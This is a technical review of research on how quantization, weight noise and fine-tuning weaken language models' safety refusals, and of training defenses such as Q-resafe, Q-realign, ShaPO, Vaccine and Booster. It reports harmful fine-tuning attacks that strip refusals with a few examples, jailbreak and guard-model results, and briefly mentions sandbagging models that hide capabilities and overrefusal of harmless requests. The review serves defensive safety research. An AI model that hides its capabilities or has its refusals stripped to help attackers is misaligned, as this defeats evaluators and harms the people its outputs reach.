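*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* reviews earlier studies of quantization, which reached conflicting conclusions. One found that heavy quantization makes models more vulnerable, but moderate quantization may help them resist jailbreaks. Another found that quantized models resist attacks transferred from other models better, but direct attacks less well. Two more found that quantization after training can weaken safety, and that methods that train the model during quantization tend to do more damage. Larger models behaved more consistently across methods.

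The paper's own tests cover three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and five methods. In English, most changes were small. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate changed by between −1.0 and +2.7 points, excluding one broken model. The largest rise amounts to about eight more harmful replies per 300. Four-bit GPTQ did the most damage in other languages, lowering the share of safe replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 15% to 7% in Korean and from 32% to 15% in Arabic. Part of this decline may reflect lost language ability rather than more compliance with harmful requests, because the judge could also label unrelated or nonsensical replies as invalid.

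GPTQ also lowered the same model's accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, from 77% to 35%, but raised its ASR on one set of harmful requests by only 0.6 points. The model could barely answer questions about safety but still refused harmful requests. An 8-bit method called SmoothQuant broke Gemma-7B-Instruct, which then produced only irrelevant text that the classifiers scored as an ASR of 100%. The paper leaves this combination out of its later analysis.

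Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, explains much of the disagreement. Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit versions in two settings. In the first, the reply began with eight tokens of a compliant answer, and the model had to continue. In the second, the model received a jailbreak prompt and chose its own opening. Two of the models changed, in opposite directions:

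- Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time after rounding, up from 18.0%. Human labels of a sample gave a larger but less certain rise of 19 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33.
- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

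Kaya then replaced the rounding error with other errors of the same size. Gaussian noise and shuffled copies of the real error shifted individual models by up to several points, but these shifts averaged almost zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the estimated shift. Halving the error in Llama-3.2-3B caused a drop of 5.8 points, a little over half the full effect.

This fits the safety basin well. If the weights in each group of 64 are roughly bell-shaped, rounding them to 16 evenly spaced values gives errors about 9% as large as the weights, or α ≈ 0.09 on Peng and colleagues' scale. Random noise of that size should leave average safety nearly unchanged, as it did in Kaya's tests. But the rounding error is only one direction out of billions, and a single direction can raise or lower the refusal rate.

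The result also shows that refusal rates and KL divergence respond differently to errors in the weights. KL divergence is quadratic in small weight changes, so it is the same for an error and for an equal error of the opposite sign. Kaya found that the refusal rate changes almost in proportion to the error, and that the change reverses when the error's sign is reversed. Averaging over random directions cancels such changes, so neither VISAGE nor an average over noisy copies would reveal them. A KL penalty, by contrast, would penalize equally large shifts toward refusal and toward compliance by the same amount.

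The number of bits per weight is therefore a poor predictor of safety behavior. Quantizing to Q4_K_M with llama.cpp changed neither model's behavior, but another quantization of Qwen2.5-3B with the same number of bits per weight did. Kadadekar likewise found that refusals changed by at most 3 points in every Q4_K_M version, but by up to 57 points with AWQ. For Llama-3.2-3B, the two studies found changes in opposite directions. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ reduced refusals of direct harmful requests by 21 to 23 points, while Kaya found that a standard 4-bit version refused more jailbreaks. Differences in prompts and rounding errors could both contribute.

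Kaya also measured how often rounding to 8 bits, which barely affects how well a model predicts text, changes the judge's verdict. With the compliant opening, the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of the prompts, depending on the model. The changes went both ways and nearly canceled, so the ASR barely changed. A consistency penalty could therefore prevent many of these reversals without changing the ASR, and an evaluation that reports only the ASR would show no benefit.

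### Fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data

Fine-tuning damages safety behavior far more than noise or quantization does. Peng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on ten harmful examples for five epochs, and its attack success rate (ASR) on all 520 AdvBench requests rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. Vicuna-7B-v1.5 went from 2.5% to 89.2%. With 100 harmful examples, both models exceeded 95%. When the training data also included 100 examples of safe behavior, the ASR was 0.2% for Llama 2 and 1.3% for Vicuna.

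They describe harmful fine-tuning as dragging the model out of the safety basin. They had to plot this path along the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, because that line is nearly perpendicular to any random direction. The image of dragging is a little misleading, because in Chen and colleagues' measurements, fine-tuning on harmful requests moved a model's weights thousands of times less far than random noise that the model tolerated well. The model leaves in a direction where the basin is extremely narrow, rather than at the edge found with random noise.

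This makes it doubtful that VISAGE can predict the damage from fine-tuning, as Peng and colleagues propose. Their evidence is that Llama 2 has the higher VISAGE score and had the lower ASR after fine-tuning. But they compared only two models, whose ASRs differed by about 2 points before fine-tuning and 4 points after fine-tuning on ten examples.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Dolly and Alpaca, two general instruction datasets, with all safety-related questions removed. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five epochs. They tested the resulting 150 models, which included those from a control experiment, on 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. Harmfulness, the share of requests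 that a model fulfilled, rose substantially in every case.

The rise in harmfulness varied a lot. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B had a harmfulness of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, with the same data and settings. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different results when it sampled its replies, and fine-tuned models varied more than the originals. A defense that appears to lower the attack success rate by 5 points in one training run may therefore have had no effect. Few safety experiments repeat training with several seeds, partly because of the cost.

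In the control experiment, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers instead of the human-written ones. Harmfulness stayed close to the original level, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions it was lower. The training procedure was the same, so the damage came mainly from the content or format of the human-written answers.

Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the names they give and link to belong to the versions without chat training. If they used those versions, part of the rise in harmfulness may have come from the models learning to answer instructions at all. The control experiment can't rule this out, because a model that trains on its own poor answers wouldn't learn to follow instructions either. GPT-4o-mini, a finished chat model, became less harmful after fine-tuning. However, they suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during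 or after fine-tuning, so this result doesn't settle whether fine-tuning itself makes chat models more harmful.

A reply can also be counted as fulfilling a request without causing harm. When asked for insults, a fine-tuned Llama model rambled about the economy, and the judge counted this as fulfillment. On a separate toxicity measure, the reply scored 0.04 out of 1, while the fine-tuned Mistral model's reply to the same request scored 0.90.

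### The collapse of a guard model

Guard models are classifiers that screen requests before they reach a chat model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca. The refusal rate of one of them, IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, fell from 85% to 0%.

The 85-point drop was measured on only 20 prompts, with the model going from 17 refusals to none. A keyword search classified all 20 replies as ambiguous, neither refusing nor complying. The difference between the model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts had practically disappeared. The model seems to have stopped working as a classifier, which is dangerous in a different way from a model that helps attackers. If the surrounding software lets a request through when it can't read the verdict, the guard offers no protection, and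 if it blocks the request, the system stays safe but becomes useless.

Hossain and colleagues attribute the collapse to specialization. They propose that a guard model stores its safety behavior in a few directions of its activations, which fine-tuning overwrites. The other two models don't clearly support this. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%, but LlamaGuard-3's rose from 5% to 15%. The low starting values suggest that the test is a poor fit for guard models, which are supposed to label requests, not refuse them. A search for refusal keywords can miss a correct label. In a larger test of WildGuard with another guard model as the judge, the attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, a much smaller loss of safety.

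When the fine-tuning was repeated with a consistency penalty on the activations, using the original model as the reference, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts (75%) instead of none. Chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain this difference, though a different seed might change it.

### Comparing models is not enough

All these measurements use models that someone else trained, and those models differ in many ways at once. Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 started from the same pretrained weights but differ in chat data, safety training and system prompts. Any of these could explain why one scores higher on VISAGE. Llama 2 is also known to refuse some harmless requests, and when a model refuses too readily, noise must weaken that tendency further before its ASR rises.

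Training a model to ignore noise might also weaken tests that look for hidden capabilities by adding noise to the model's weights, as Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) do in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. This is an inference, and they did not test it.

We can't tell from these measurements whether a consistency penalty would have made any of these models more stable. To find out, researchers would need to train two copies of one model on the same safety data, one with the penalty and one without, and then perturb both in the same way, using several seeds for each.

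## Training experiments against noise and quantization

A developer can protect a model's refusals from quantization either during compression or earlier, during safety training. During compression, the developer knows the exact rounding and can correct for it. During safety training, the developer can only make the model tolerate disturbances in general, because other people may choose the number format later. Researchers have used output matching mainly during compression. Zeroth-order refinement and ShaPO prepare the model before compression, but they are loss-robust methods, so they provide only indirect evidence about consistency penalties.

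### Contrastive Alignment Quantization

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, apply a KL penalty directly to quantization. At W4A4, a few very large activations do much of the damage, because they stretch the 16 available values over a wide range. A common remedy is to multiply each layer's weights W by a matrix T, and the incoming activations X by its inverse, before rounding:

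$$WX = (WT)(T^{-1}X)$$

Without rounding, T makes no difference to the result. With rounding, a good T evens out the large values and shrinks the errors. Wee and colleagues keep the model's weights frozen and train only these matrices, using 128 samples of Wikipedia text. Their loss is

$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{tuned}}^{A}\,\|\,p_{\text{quant}}^{A}\big) - 0.75\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{pre}}^{B}\,\|\,p_{\text{quant}}^{B}\big)$$

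A contains the 500 tokens with the highest probability under the safety-tuned model. B contains the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the safety-tuned model and its pre-trained predecessor. Each distribution is rescaled to sum to 1 over its set. The first term is an ordinary consistency penalty with the safety-tuned model as the reference. The second term rewards distance from the pre-trained model, which had no safety training.

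Wee and colleagues compared this loss with three methods that only match the original model, all in the same quantization framework. They measured safety with SafetyBench and general knowledge with MMLU.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | MMLU | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, unquantized | 6.14 | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Safety-tuned, unquantized | 7.23 | 68.3% | 62.6% |
| W4A4, squared error | 8.37 | 62.2% | 57.2% |
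| W4A4, KL over all tokens | 8.28 | 62.3% | 58.0% |
| W4A4, KL over the likeliest tokens | 8.29 | 62.8% | 57.5% |
| W4A4, contrastive loss | 8.41 | 62.7% | 60.1% |

The best earlier quantization method in their main comparison, OSTQuant, also scored 57.5%. The contrastive loss therefore recovered about half of the accuracy OSTQuant lost. Its gain over plain KL matching was slightly smaller, at 2.1 points. Other models had less to gain. Llama-2-7B scored 49.7% with the contrastive loss and 48.9% with OSTQuant, and Qwen2-7B scored 66.8% and 66.5%. SafetyBench has 11,435 questions, so a single score has a standard error of nearly half a point, and the 0.3-point gain on Qwen2-7B is very weak evidence of an improvement.

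Wee and colleagues conclude that matching outputs on generic text does not protect safety. They argue that ordinary matching treats all tokens alike, while safety training changes the probabilities of relatively few. A simpler explanation is that low divergence on Wikipedia text places no limit on the divergence for harmful requests. But the table doesn't show that safety suffered more than anything else. With the three kinds of ordinary matching, SafetyBench accuracy fell by 4.6 to 5.4 points and MMLU accuracy by 5.5 to 6.0.

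The contrastive loss raised SafetyBench accuracy but not MMLU accuracy, which is harder to explain as a general improvement. The largest gain, 8.4 points over OSTQuant, came on questions about privacy and property. It isn't clear why, because the Wikipedia samples presumably contain few if any harmful requests, so set B would mostly contain tokens that chat training made more or less likely for reasons unrelated to safety.

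SafetyBench is also a poor measure of refusals, because a model can recognize harm in a multiple-choice question and still comply with a harmful request. Conversely, in the study of critical weight protection, SafetyBench accuracy dropped sharply while the attack success rate (ASR) hardly changed. Wee and colleagues tested refusals of AdvBench requests on Qwen2-7B, and their method did better there too. But they ran this test on only one model, the one with a negligible SafetyBench gain.

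### How far the contrastive loss can be trusted

The main result depends on two settings, the weight of the second term and the number of tokens in each set. SafetyBench accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B was 58.6% with a weight of 0.1, 58.7% with 0.2, 58.1% with 0.5, 60.1% with 0.75 and 59.0% with 1. Accuracy was slightly lower with 5 or 50 tokens than without the second term, and highest with 500. Neighboring settings differ by one or two points in either direction, although Wee and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. They compared settings and reported the best combination on the same test, so part of the 2.6-point gain over OSTQuant is probably luck.

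Their appendix also contains a mathematical error. It argues that, with a weight of 1 and the whole vocabulary, the loss is lowest when the quantized model matches the safety-tuned one exactly. Suppose the pre-trained model refuses a request with probability 0.5 and the safety-tuned model with probability 0.9. If the quantized model also refuses with probability 0.9, the loss is

$$0 - \big(0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1}\big) \approx -0.51$$

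If the model refuses with probability 0.99, the loss is much lower, at 0.14 − 1.61 = −1.47. The loss falls without limit as the probability approaches 1. A weight of 0.75 doesn't prevent this, since the two values are then −0.38 and −1.07.

The loss therefore rewards a quantized model for overshooting its reference, whereas a consistency penalty would count the overshoot as an error. In practice, T limits how far the model can overshoot, because T affects the output only through the rounding errors. Even so, the version with the whole vocabulary and a weight of 1 became unstable, and its perplexity rose to 69,031, compared with 8.43 for the selected sets of 500 tokens. Overshooting could also make a model refuse too often, so a test on harmless requests would be useful.

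### Distillation into low-precision models

Plain KL matching has a second use in quantization, as a way to train the weights themselves. In quantization-aware distillation, the original model serves as a frozen teacher and the quantized copy as a student. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(z_T(x)/\tau)\,\|\,\sigma(z_S(x)/\tau)\big)\Big]$$

where $z_T$ and $z_S$ are the raw scores of the teacher and the student, σ is the softmax function, and τ is a temperature that makes both distributions flatter when it exceeds 1. This is the general formula for a consistency penalty without a task loss, with rounding as the perturbation.

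Developers use it for NVFP4, a 4-bit format from NVIDIA that rounds values in blocks of 16. According to *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), the format takes about 1.8 times less memory than 8-bit numbers and can make text generation two to three times as fast. Rounding without further training often noticeably reduces accuracy, particularly in small models and those trained with reinforcement learning.

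The older alternative, quantization-aware training, minimizes the task loss on the rounded model, so it is a loss-robust method. For a chat model, this can mean repeating supervised training, reinforcement learning and merging several models. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) argues that repeating these stages is impractical and that quantization-aware training may damage the model's abilities, while simple KL distillation works well. Distillation can also use incomplete or synthetic training data.

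With distillation, a developer who no longer has the safety training data can still copy refusals from the teacher, because the loss requires only prompts, not correct answers. But the student copies refusals reliably only if the teacher refuses some of those prompts. The goal of the NVFP4 work is to recover accuracy, and Kadadekar's tests suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to refusals.

### Learning from the original model's answers

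Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, measured refusals directly. For each prompt, their method samples one answer from the original model and one from the quantized model. It then labels the original model's answer $y_w$ as better and the quantized model's answer $y_l$ as worse, without asking a human or a judge. The quantized model learns from these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

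$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_Q(y_w|x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_Q(y_l|x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, $\pi_Q$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{Q_0}$ is the quantized model before training, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from that starting point. The loss falls when the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

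At the first training step, the average gradient of this DPO loss is β/2 times that of the KL divergence from the original model to the quantized one. The model in training is still $\pi_{Q_0}$, so the worse answer is a sample from its own distribution. The average gradient of the log-probability of such samples is zero, as in the derivation of the Fisher information, so only the better answer contributes. As training continues, DPO also pushes the model away from its old answers, much as the contrastive loss pushes a quantized model away from its pre-trained predecessor.

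The push may account for much of the benefit. Chen and colleagues compared training methods on 4-bit versions of Llama-2-7B-chat, whose ASR before quantization was 0.3%:

| Method of quantization | Supervised training | DPO | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-QAT | 12.4% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| QLoRA | 26.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The description suggests that all three methods used the pairs of sampled answers. If so, supervised training on the better answers was a sampled form of KL matching. It left a much higher ASR than DPO did, but two epochs may have been too few, since exact matching would by definition restore the original refusals.

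Q-resafe differs from ordinary DPO mainly in updating only the weights that matter most for safety. It scores each weight by multiplying its value by the gradient of the loss, and repeats the selection during training. Updating fewer weights saved time but did not improve safety. In a separate test, updating all the weights took 2.1 hours of GPU time and gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.6%, while updating the top 60% took 1.2 hours and gave 1.8%. Updating only the top 20% gave an ASR of 13.9%.

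In the main comparison, after training on harmless conversations, 4-bit Llama-2-7B-chat had an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.8% with Q-resafe, 16.9% with LLM-QAT and 42.5% with QLoRA. Gemma-7B-Instruct had an ASR of 9.2% before quantization, compared with 10.1% after Q-resafe and 20.7% after LLM-QAT. Rounding probably caused only a small part of the damage that Q-resafe avoided. LLM-QAT and QLoRA include fine-tuning, and their 8-bit versions of Llama-2-7B-chat had ASRs almost as high as the 4-bit ones, at 15.1% and 41.7%. Fine-tuning on other people's answers is a likelier cause, because Fraser and colleagues found little damage when a model trained on its own answers.

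The same difference complicates the results with harmful data. After training on 100 harmful examples, the 4-bit Llama-2-7B-chat had an attack success rate of 93.8% with LLM-QAT and 14.1% with Q-resafe. But Q-resafe's published algorithm takes only the prompts from a dataset and generates new answers with the two models. If the experiment followed that algorithm, the harmful answers were never used in training, and the result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker trained on them.

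### When the reference is already unsafe

Matching a reference is no help if fine-tuning has already damaged it. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, address this case by using quantization to repair a fine-tuned model. They first take the chat model as it was before fine-tuning and train a simple linear classifier for each layer, which separates activations caused by harmless prompts from those caused by harmful ones. They then quantize the fine-tuned model to 8-bit weights and activations and adjust the scaling and clipping of values to serve two different objectives:

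- For harmless prompts, each layer's output should stay close to that of the fine-tuned model.
- For harmful prompts, the activations should move further to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, where the original chat model would have put them.

The method applies a consistency penalty to activations on harmless prompts. It deliberately omits the penalty on harmful prompts, because enforcing consistency there would only preserve the damage.

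Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on five mixtures of Alpaca data in which 0% to 20% of the examples were malicious. The harmful score, a measure of unsafe replies to AdvBench requests, averaged 37.3% without a defense, 12.7% with the best competing defense and 7.6% with Q-realign. With 20% malicious data, Q-realign lowered the score from 51.0% to 11.0%. Average MMLU accuracy was 47.2% with Q-realign and 47.9% without a defense.

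The procedure took less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card and needs harmful prompts but no model answers to them. However, the results concern damage from fine-tuning, and the competing methods ran without quantization. The results show that rounding choices can move a model toward refusal, which fits Kaya's finding that individual rounding errors can shift refusals in either direction. They leave open how well refusals would survive if someone else later quantized the repaired model in another format.

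### Zeroth-order refinement

Liu and colleagues try to make the model robust before anyone quantizes it. Their method has three stages:

1. Ordinary safety training runs for 100 steps on 800 examples.
2. The method disturbs one layer at a time, once with random noise and once by quantizing it, and records how much the safety loss rises. It selects the layers with the largest combined rise, which in Llama-3-8B-Instruct were layers 12, 24, 29 and 31.
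3. Ten refinement steps update only those layers. Each one estimates the gradient of the loss f from paired weight shifts of βv and −βv, where v is a random direction:

$$\hat g = \frac{f(\theta+\beta v) - f(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

The method is called zeroth-order because its refinement steps estimate the gradient from loss values alone instead of computing it. When β equals the noise scale ρ, this estimate points on average up the slope of the noise-averaged loss $f_\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_v[f(\theta+\rho v)]$. The theorem behind the method concerns the gap $f_\rho(\theta) - f(\theta)$, the average rise in loss caused by noise. If ordinary training has reached a point where the gradient of f is exactly zero, one sufficiently small refinement step reduces the expected gap, because the step lowers $f_\rho$ by an amount proportional to the step size η, while f can change only in proportion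 to η².

The theorem also assumes that the loss is smooth and doesn't change too steeply, and that the noise-averaged loss still has a nonzero gradient. Its first condition, that the gradient of f is zero, is doubtful in practice because nothing ensures that 100 steps of training will reach such a point. If the gradient of f isn't zero, a step can lower f faster than $f_\rho$, which widens the gap between them even though both losses improve.

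The theorem also limits the step size η severely, and the limit shrinks as the number of weights grows. With 8 billion weights, β = 0.001, and the theorem's other constants all set to 1, η would have to be below about one millionth. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.015. The real constants are unknown, so the theorem may or may not apply to the actual runs. It also doesn't cover rounding or the size of the improvement.

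The measurements show that ordinary safety training did most of the work. The table gives the HarmBench ASR of Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Disturbance | Original model | After safety training | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| W4A16 | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| W4A4 | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Weight noise (σ = 2) | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise (α = 0.10) | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

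At W4A4, safety training accounts for 11.0 of the 13.4 points. It made the model both safer when undisturbed and more stable. The rise in ASR caused by W4A4 shrank from 15 points to 8, and the rise caused by W4A16 shrank from 10.3 to 2.3. A developer who wants refusals to survive quantization might therefore gain more from additional ordinary safety training than from a special robustness method.

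### How many prompts lie behind the difference

With about 300 prompts, the drop from 14.7% to 12.3% at W4A4 means 37 successful attacks instead of 44, a difference smaller than the standard error for two independent tests. But both models answered the same prompts, so counting the verdicts that changed in each direction gives a sharper comparison. If exactly seven changed, all toward refusal, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If 14 changed toward refusal and seven toward compliance, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 19% of the time. The second case is quite plausible, because 9 to 30 of 300 verdicts would change at the rates Kaya found for 8-bit rounding.

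Llama Guard 3 recorded a larger improvement at W4A4, from 25.0% to 17.7%, or 22 fewer successful attacks. This drop is harder to attribute to sampling error, although it is also the largest of many comparisons. Refining the whole model changed the results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct only slightly. Its HarmBench ASR at W4A16 fell from 27.7% to 8.7% after safety training, then to 7.7% after refinement. At W4A4, the model still could not produce ordinary text.

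Even where the improvement is real, greater robustness may not be the cause. Liu and colleagues repeated the refinement of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on layers chosen by SNIP and WANDA, two scores that developers normally use to decide which weights to delete. Without perturbation, all three refined models had a HarmBench ASR of 7.0% and a perplexity of 9.42. At W4A4, the ASR was 12.3% with their own choice of layers, 16.7% with SNIP and 19.3% with WANDA. Refining the layers chosen by SNIP or WANDA made the quantized model less safe than not refining it.

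Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that they had found the right layers. But refinement trains against random weight noise, so a better choice of layers should help most under that noise, and all three models had the same HarmBench ASR there (10.7%). The differences appeared mainly under quantization, where a very small change in the weights can make some of them round to different values. Each refinement may simply have produced different rounding errors, some of which happened to do less damage.

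Saving the weights in a different format, rather than refinement, could have caused the drop in ASR under weight noise from 12.0% to 10.7%. The published settings mention bfloat16, a 16-bit format with few digits of precision, only for the runs limited to selected layers. Refinement of the whole model, for which they don't mention it, left the ASR under this noise at 12.0%.

In a control comparison, ten refinement steps gave a lower average ASR than ten more steps of ordinary safety training under every disturbance tested, which suggests that extra training alone does not explain the gains. The refinement steps added only 13% to the training time and needed about a third of the memory. Repeating the comparison with several random seeds would show whether the advantage is reliable. A KL penalty would be easy to test in the same setup, because each refinement step already runs the model with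 two disturbed sets of weights.

### Worst-case noise on safety-related neurons

ShaPO, the sharpness-aware method of Yang and colleagues, trains against the worst-case weight change instead of random noise, and it restricts this change to neurons that seem related to safety. To find these neurons, Yang and colleagues train a linear classifier to tell safe from unsafe replies by their last-layer activations, then select the 1% of neurons whose output directions are most similar to the classifier's. They found that when they chose neurons this way, disturbing less than 0.5% of all neurons accounted for more than 80% of the worst-case rise in loss.

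Every fifth training step, ShaPO computes the gradient of the loss for the selected weights and moves them a fixed distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss. It computes a second gradient at this disturbed point and uses it to update all the weights of the undisturbed model. The loss is usually a form of DPO in which a safe reply is preferred to an unsafe one. A second version takes its preferences from a separate model that scores replies for harm. Neither version compares the disturbed model's output with the undisturbed model's.

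The headline results are very good. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on one safety dataset and tested it on four others with two judges. The average ASR was 22.9% with ordinary DPO, 2.1% with Dr.DPO (a variant designed for unreliable preference labels), and 1.4% with ShaPO. Most of the improvement over DPO does not come from the weight perturbation, however. A separate comparison used the plain DPO loss throughout and changed only where the perturbation was applied:

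| Weights disturbed | ASR, MD-Judge | ASR, NVIDIA judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| Randomly chosen neurons | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| All | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| Safety-related neurons | 26.3% | 14.1% |

With this loss, the worst-case perturbation lowered the ASR by two or three points, and restricting it to safety-related neurons accounted for at most one of those points. On new prompts from the training dataset, the restricted version did slightly worse than plain DPO according to MD-Judge (27.3% against 26.6%) and slightly better according to the other judge. The much lower headline figures must therefore depend on combining ShaPO with a stronger loss such as Dr.DPO. All the test sets measure safety, so they don't show whether a model with an ASR near zero still answers harmless requests.

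Yang and colleagues tested robustness to new kinds of harmful requests and to training data with up to 40% of the preferences reversed. They did not add noise to the finished models, quantize them or fine-tune them again, so the only evidence about later weight changes is indirect. The largest curvature of the loss was 25.2 in the base model, 15.0 after DPO, 9.5 after Dr.DPO and 6.2 after ShaPO. If the safety margin stayed the same, the formula for the safe radius implies that the weights could move about 23% further after ShaPO than after Dr.DPO before the loss crossed the threshold.

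However, that formula leaves out the gradient, and greater confidence can also lower curvature, as it did in Walter and colleagues' classifiers. Even ordinary DPO, which uses no perturbation, lowered curvature considerably. Quantizing the DPO, Dr.DPO and ShaPO models in the same format and counting their refusals would be a much more direct test, and would take far less computation than training them did.

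## Training experiments that prepare a model for later fine-tuning

A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service trains a model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tunes it on data that customers upload. This data may be harmless or include harmful examples that the developer's filters miss. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can fine-tune the model on any data. To keep the model refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, the developer can build a defense into the safety training, before knowing who will fine-tune the model or on what data.

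The developer applies such a defense only once, whereas a defense that acts during fine-tuning adds work for every customer. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first kind is also the only one that still applies to published weights. The paper distinguishes accidental tampering, where benign fine-tuning weakens refusals, from malicious tampering. A customer with harmless data usually trains once with ordinary settings, while an attacker can try many settings and keep the most harmful result.

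### Training against the worst shift in activations

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, fine-tuned a safety-trained model on data with a growing share of harmful examples. The larger the share, the further the model's activations on the original safety data moved, and the more often it complied with harmful requests. A change ΔW in a layer's weights shifts that layer's output by ΔW x for an input x. They reasoned that a model trained to tolerate shifted activations should also tolerate the weight changes that cause such shifts. Their training objective is

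$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x;\varepsilon),\,y)\big]$$

where x is a harmful request, y is a safe answer, and ε contains the shifts for all layers, with total length at most ρ. Each training step has three parts:

1. Run the model on a batch of requests and compute the gradient of the safety loss with respect to each layer's activations.
2. Shift each layer's activations along its gradient, the direction that raises the loss fastest. The length ρ is split among the layers in proportion to their gradients.
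3. Run the model again with these shifts in place and update the weights to lower the loss.

If two layers have gradients of lengths 3 and 4, the combined gradient has length 5. For ρ = 2, the shifts have lengths 1.2 and 1.6, and the loss should rise by about 1.2 × 3 + 1.6 × 4 = 10. The second run doubles the time per training step but uses almost no extra memory.

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful requests with safe and unsafe answers. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, mostly sentiment classification, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) with a moderation model as the judge.

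| Harmful share of user data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% |

Vaccine had much of its advantage even when the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples. Adding 5% harmful examples raised the ASR by 0.4 points with Vaccine and 4.0 points without it, so Vaccine made the model more stable against a weak attack. But adding 20% raised the ASR by 14.2 points with Vaccine and 11.4 points without it. The Vaccine model was also far from safe before any user fine-tuning, with an ASR of 43.8%.

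Random noise was less effective than the worst-case shifts. At one noise level, the ASR was 56.0%, compared with 49.0% for a worst-case shift, and accuracy on the customer's task fell to 73.8%, compared with 93.6%. The strongest noise lowered the ASR to 16.6%, but it also lowered task accuracy to 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. This fits the mathematical analysis, in which random noise rarely points in the directions fine-tuning takes.

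Perturbing only some layers may work better than perturbing all of them. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports an ASR of 14.6% when only the first 20 or so layers of a 32-layer model were perturbed, compared with 23.8% when all 32 were. Its method samples a few layers at each training step, favoring those with large gradients on harmful answers, and perturbs and trains only those layers. The ASR was up to 8.2 points lower than with Vaccine, and training used 32% less memory, so a 7-billion-parameter model fitted on a consumer graphics card.

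It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from choosing the right layers. The total length ρ stays the same, so each selected layer gets a larger shift, and freezing the other layers also changes the training.

### Training against a harmful weight step

Vaccine needs only safe answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, also used harmful ones, which allowed them to simulate the attack itself. They minimize

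$$f(\theta) + \lambda\big[h(\theta) - h(\theta')\big], \qquad \theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\|\nabla h(\theta)\|}$$

where f is the safety loss and h is the loss on harmful answers, which falls as the model gets better at giving them. θ′ is the model after one harmful fine-tuning step of length α, so the bracket measures how much that step helps an attacker. Leaving out a term with second derivatives, the training gradient is

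$$\nabla f(\theta) + \lambda\big[\nabla h(\theta) - \nabla h(\theta')\big]$$

An update along this gradient lowers the harmful loss at the current weights and raises it at θ′, which flattens the slope between them. The model therefore learns harmful answers more slowly, but does not necessarily become worse at giving them. When harmful fine-tuning began, the Booster model had a lower harmful loss than the ordinary model, but its loss then fell much more slowly.

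In the main experiments, 10% of the user data was harmful and each run went through the data 20 times. The table gives the ASR of Llama-2-7B:

| User examples | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 63.9% | 53.6% | 20.1% |
| 2,000 | 74.0% | 66.7% | 33.6% |
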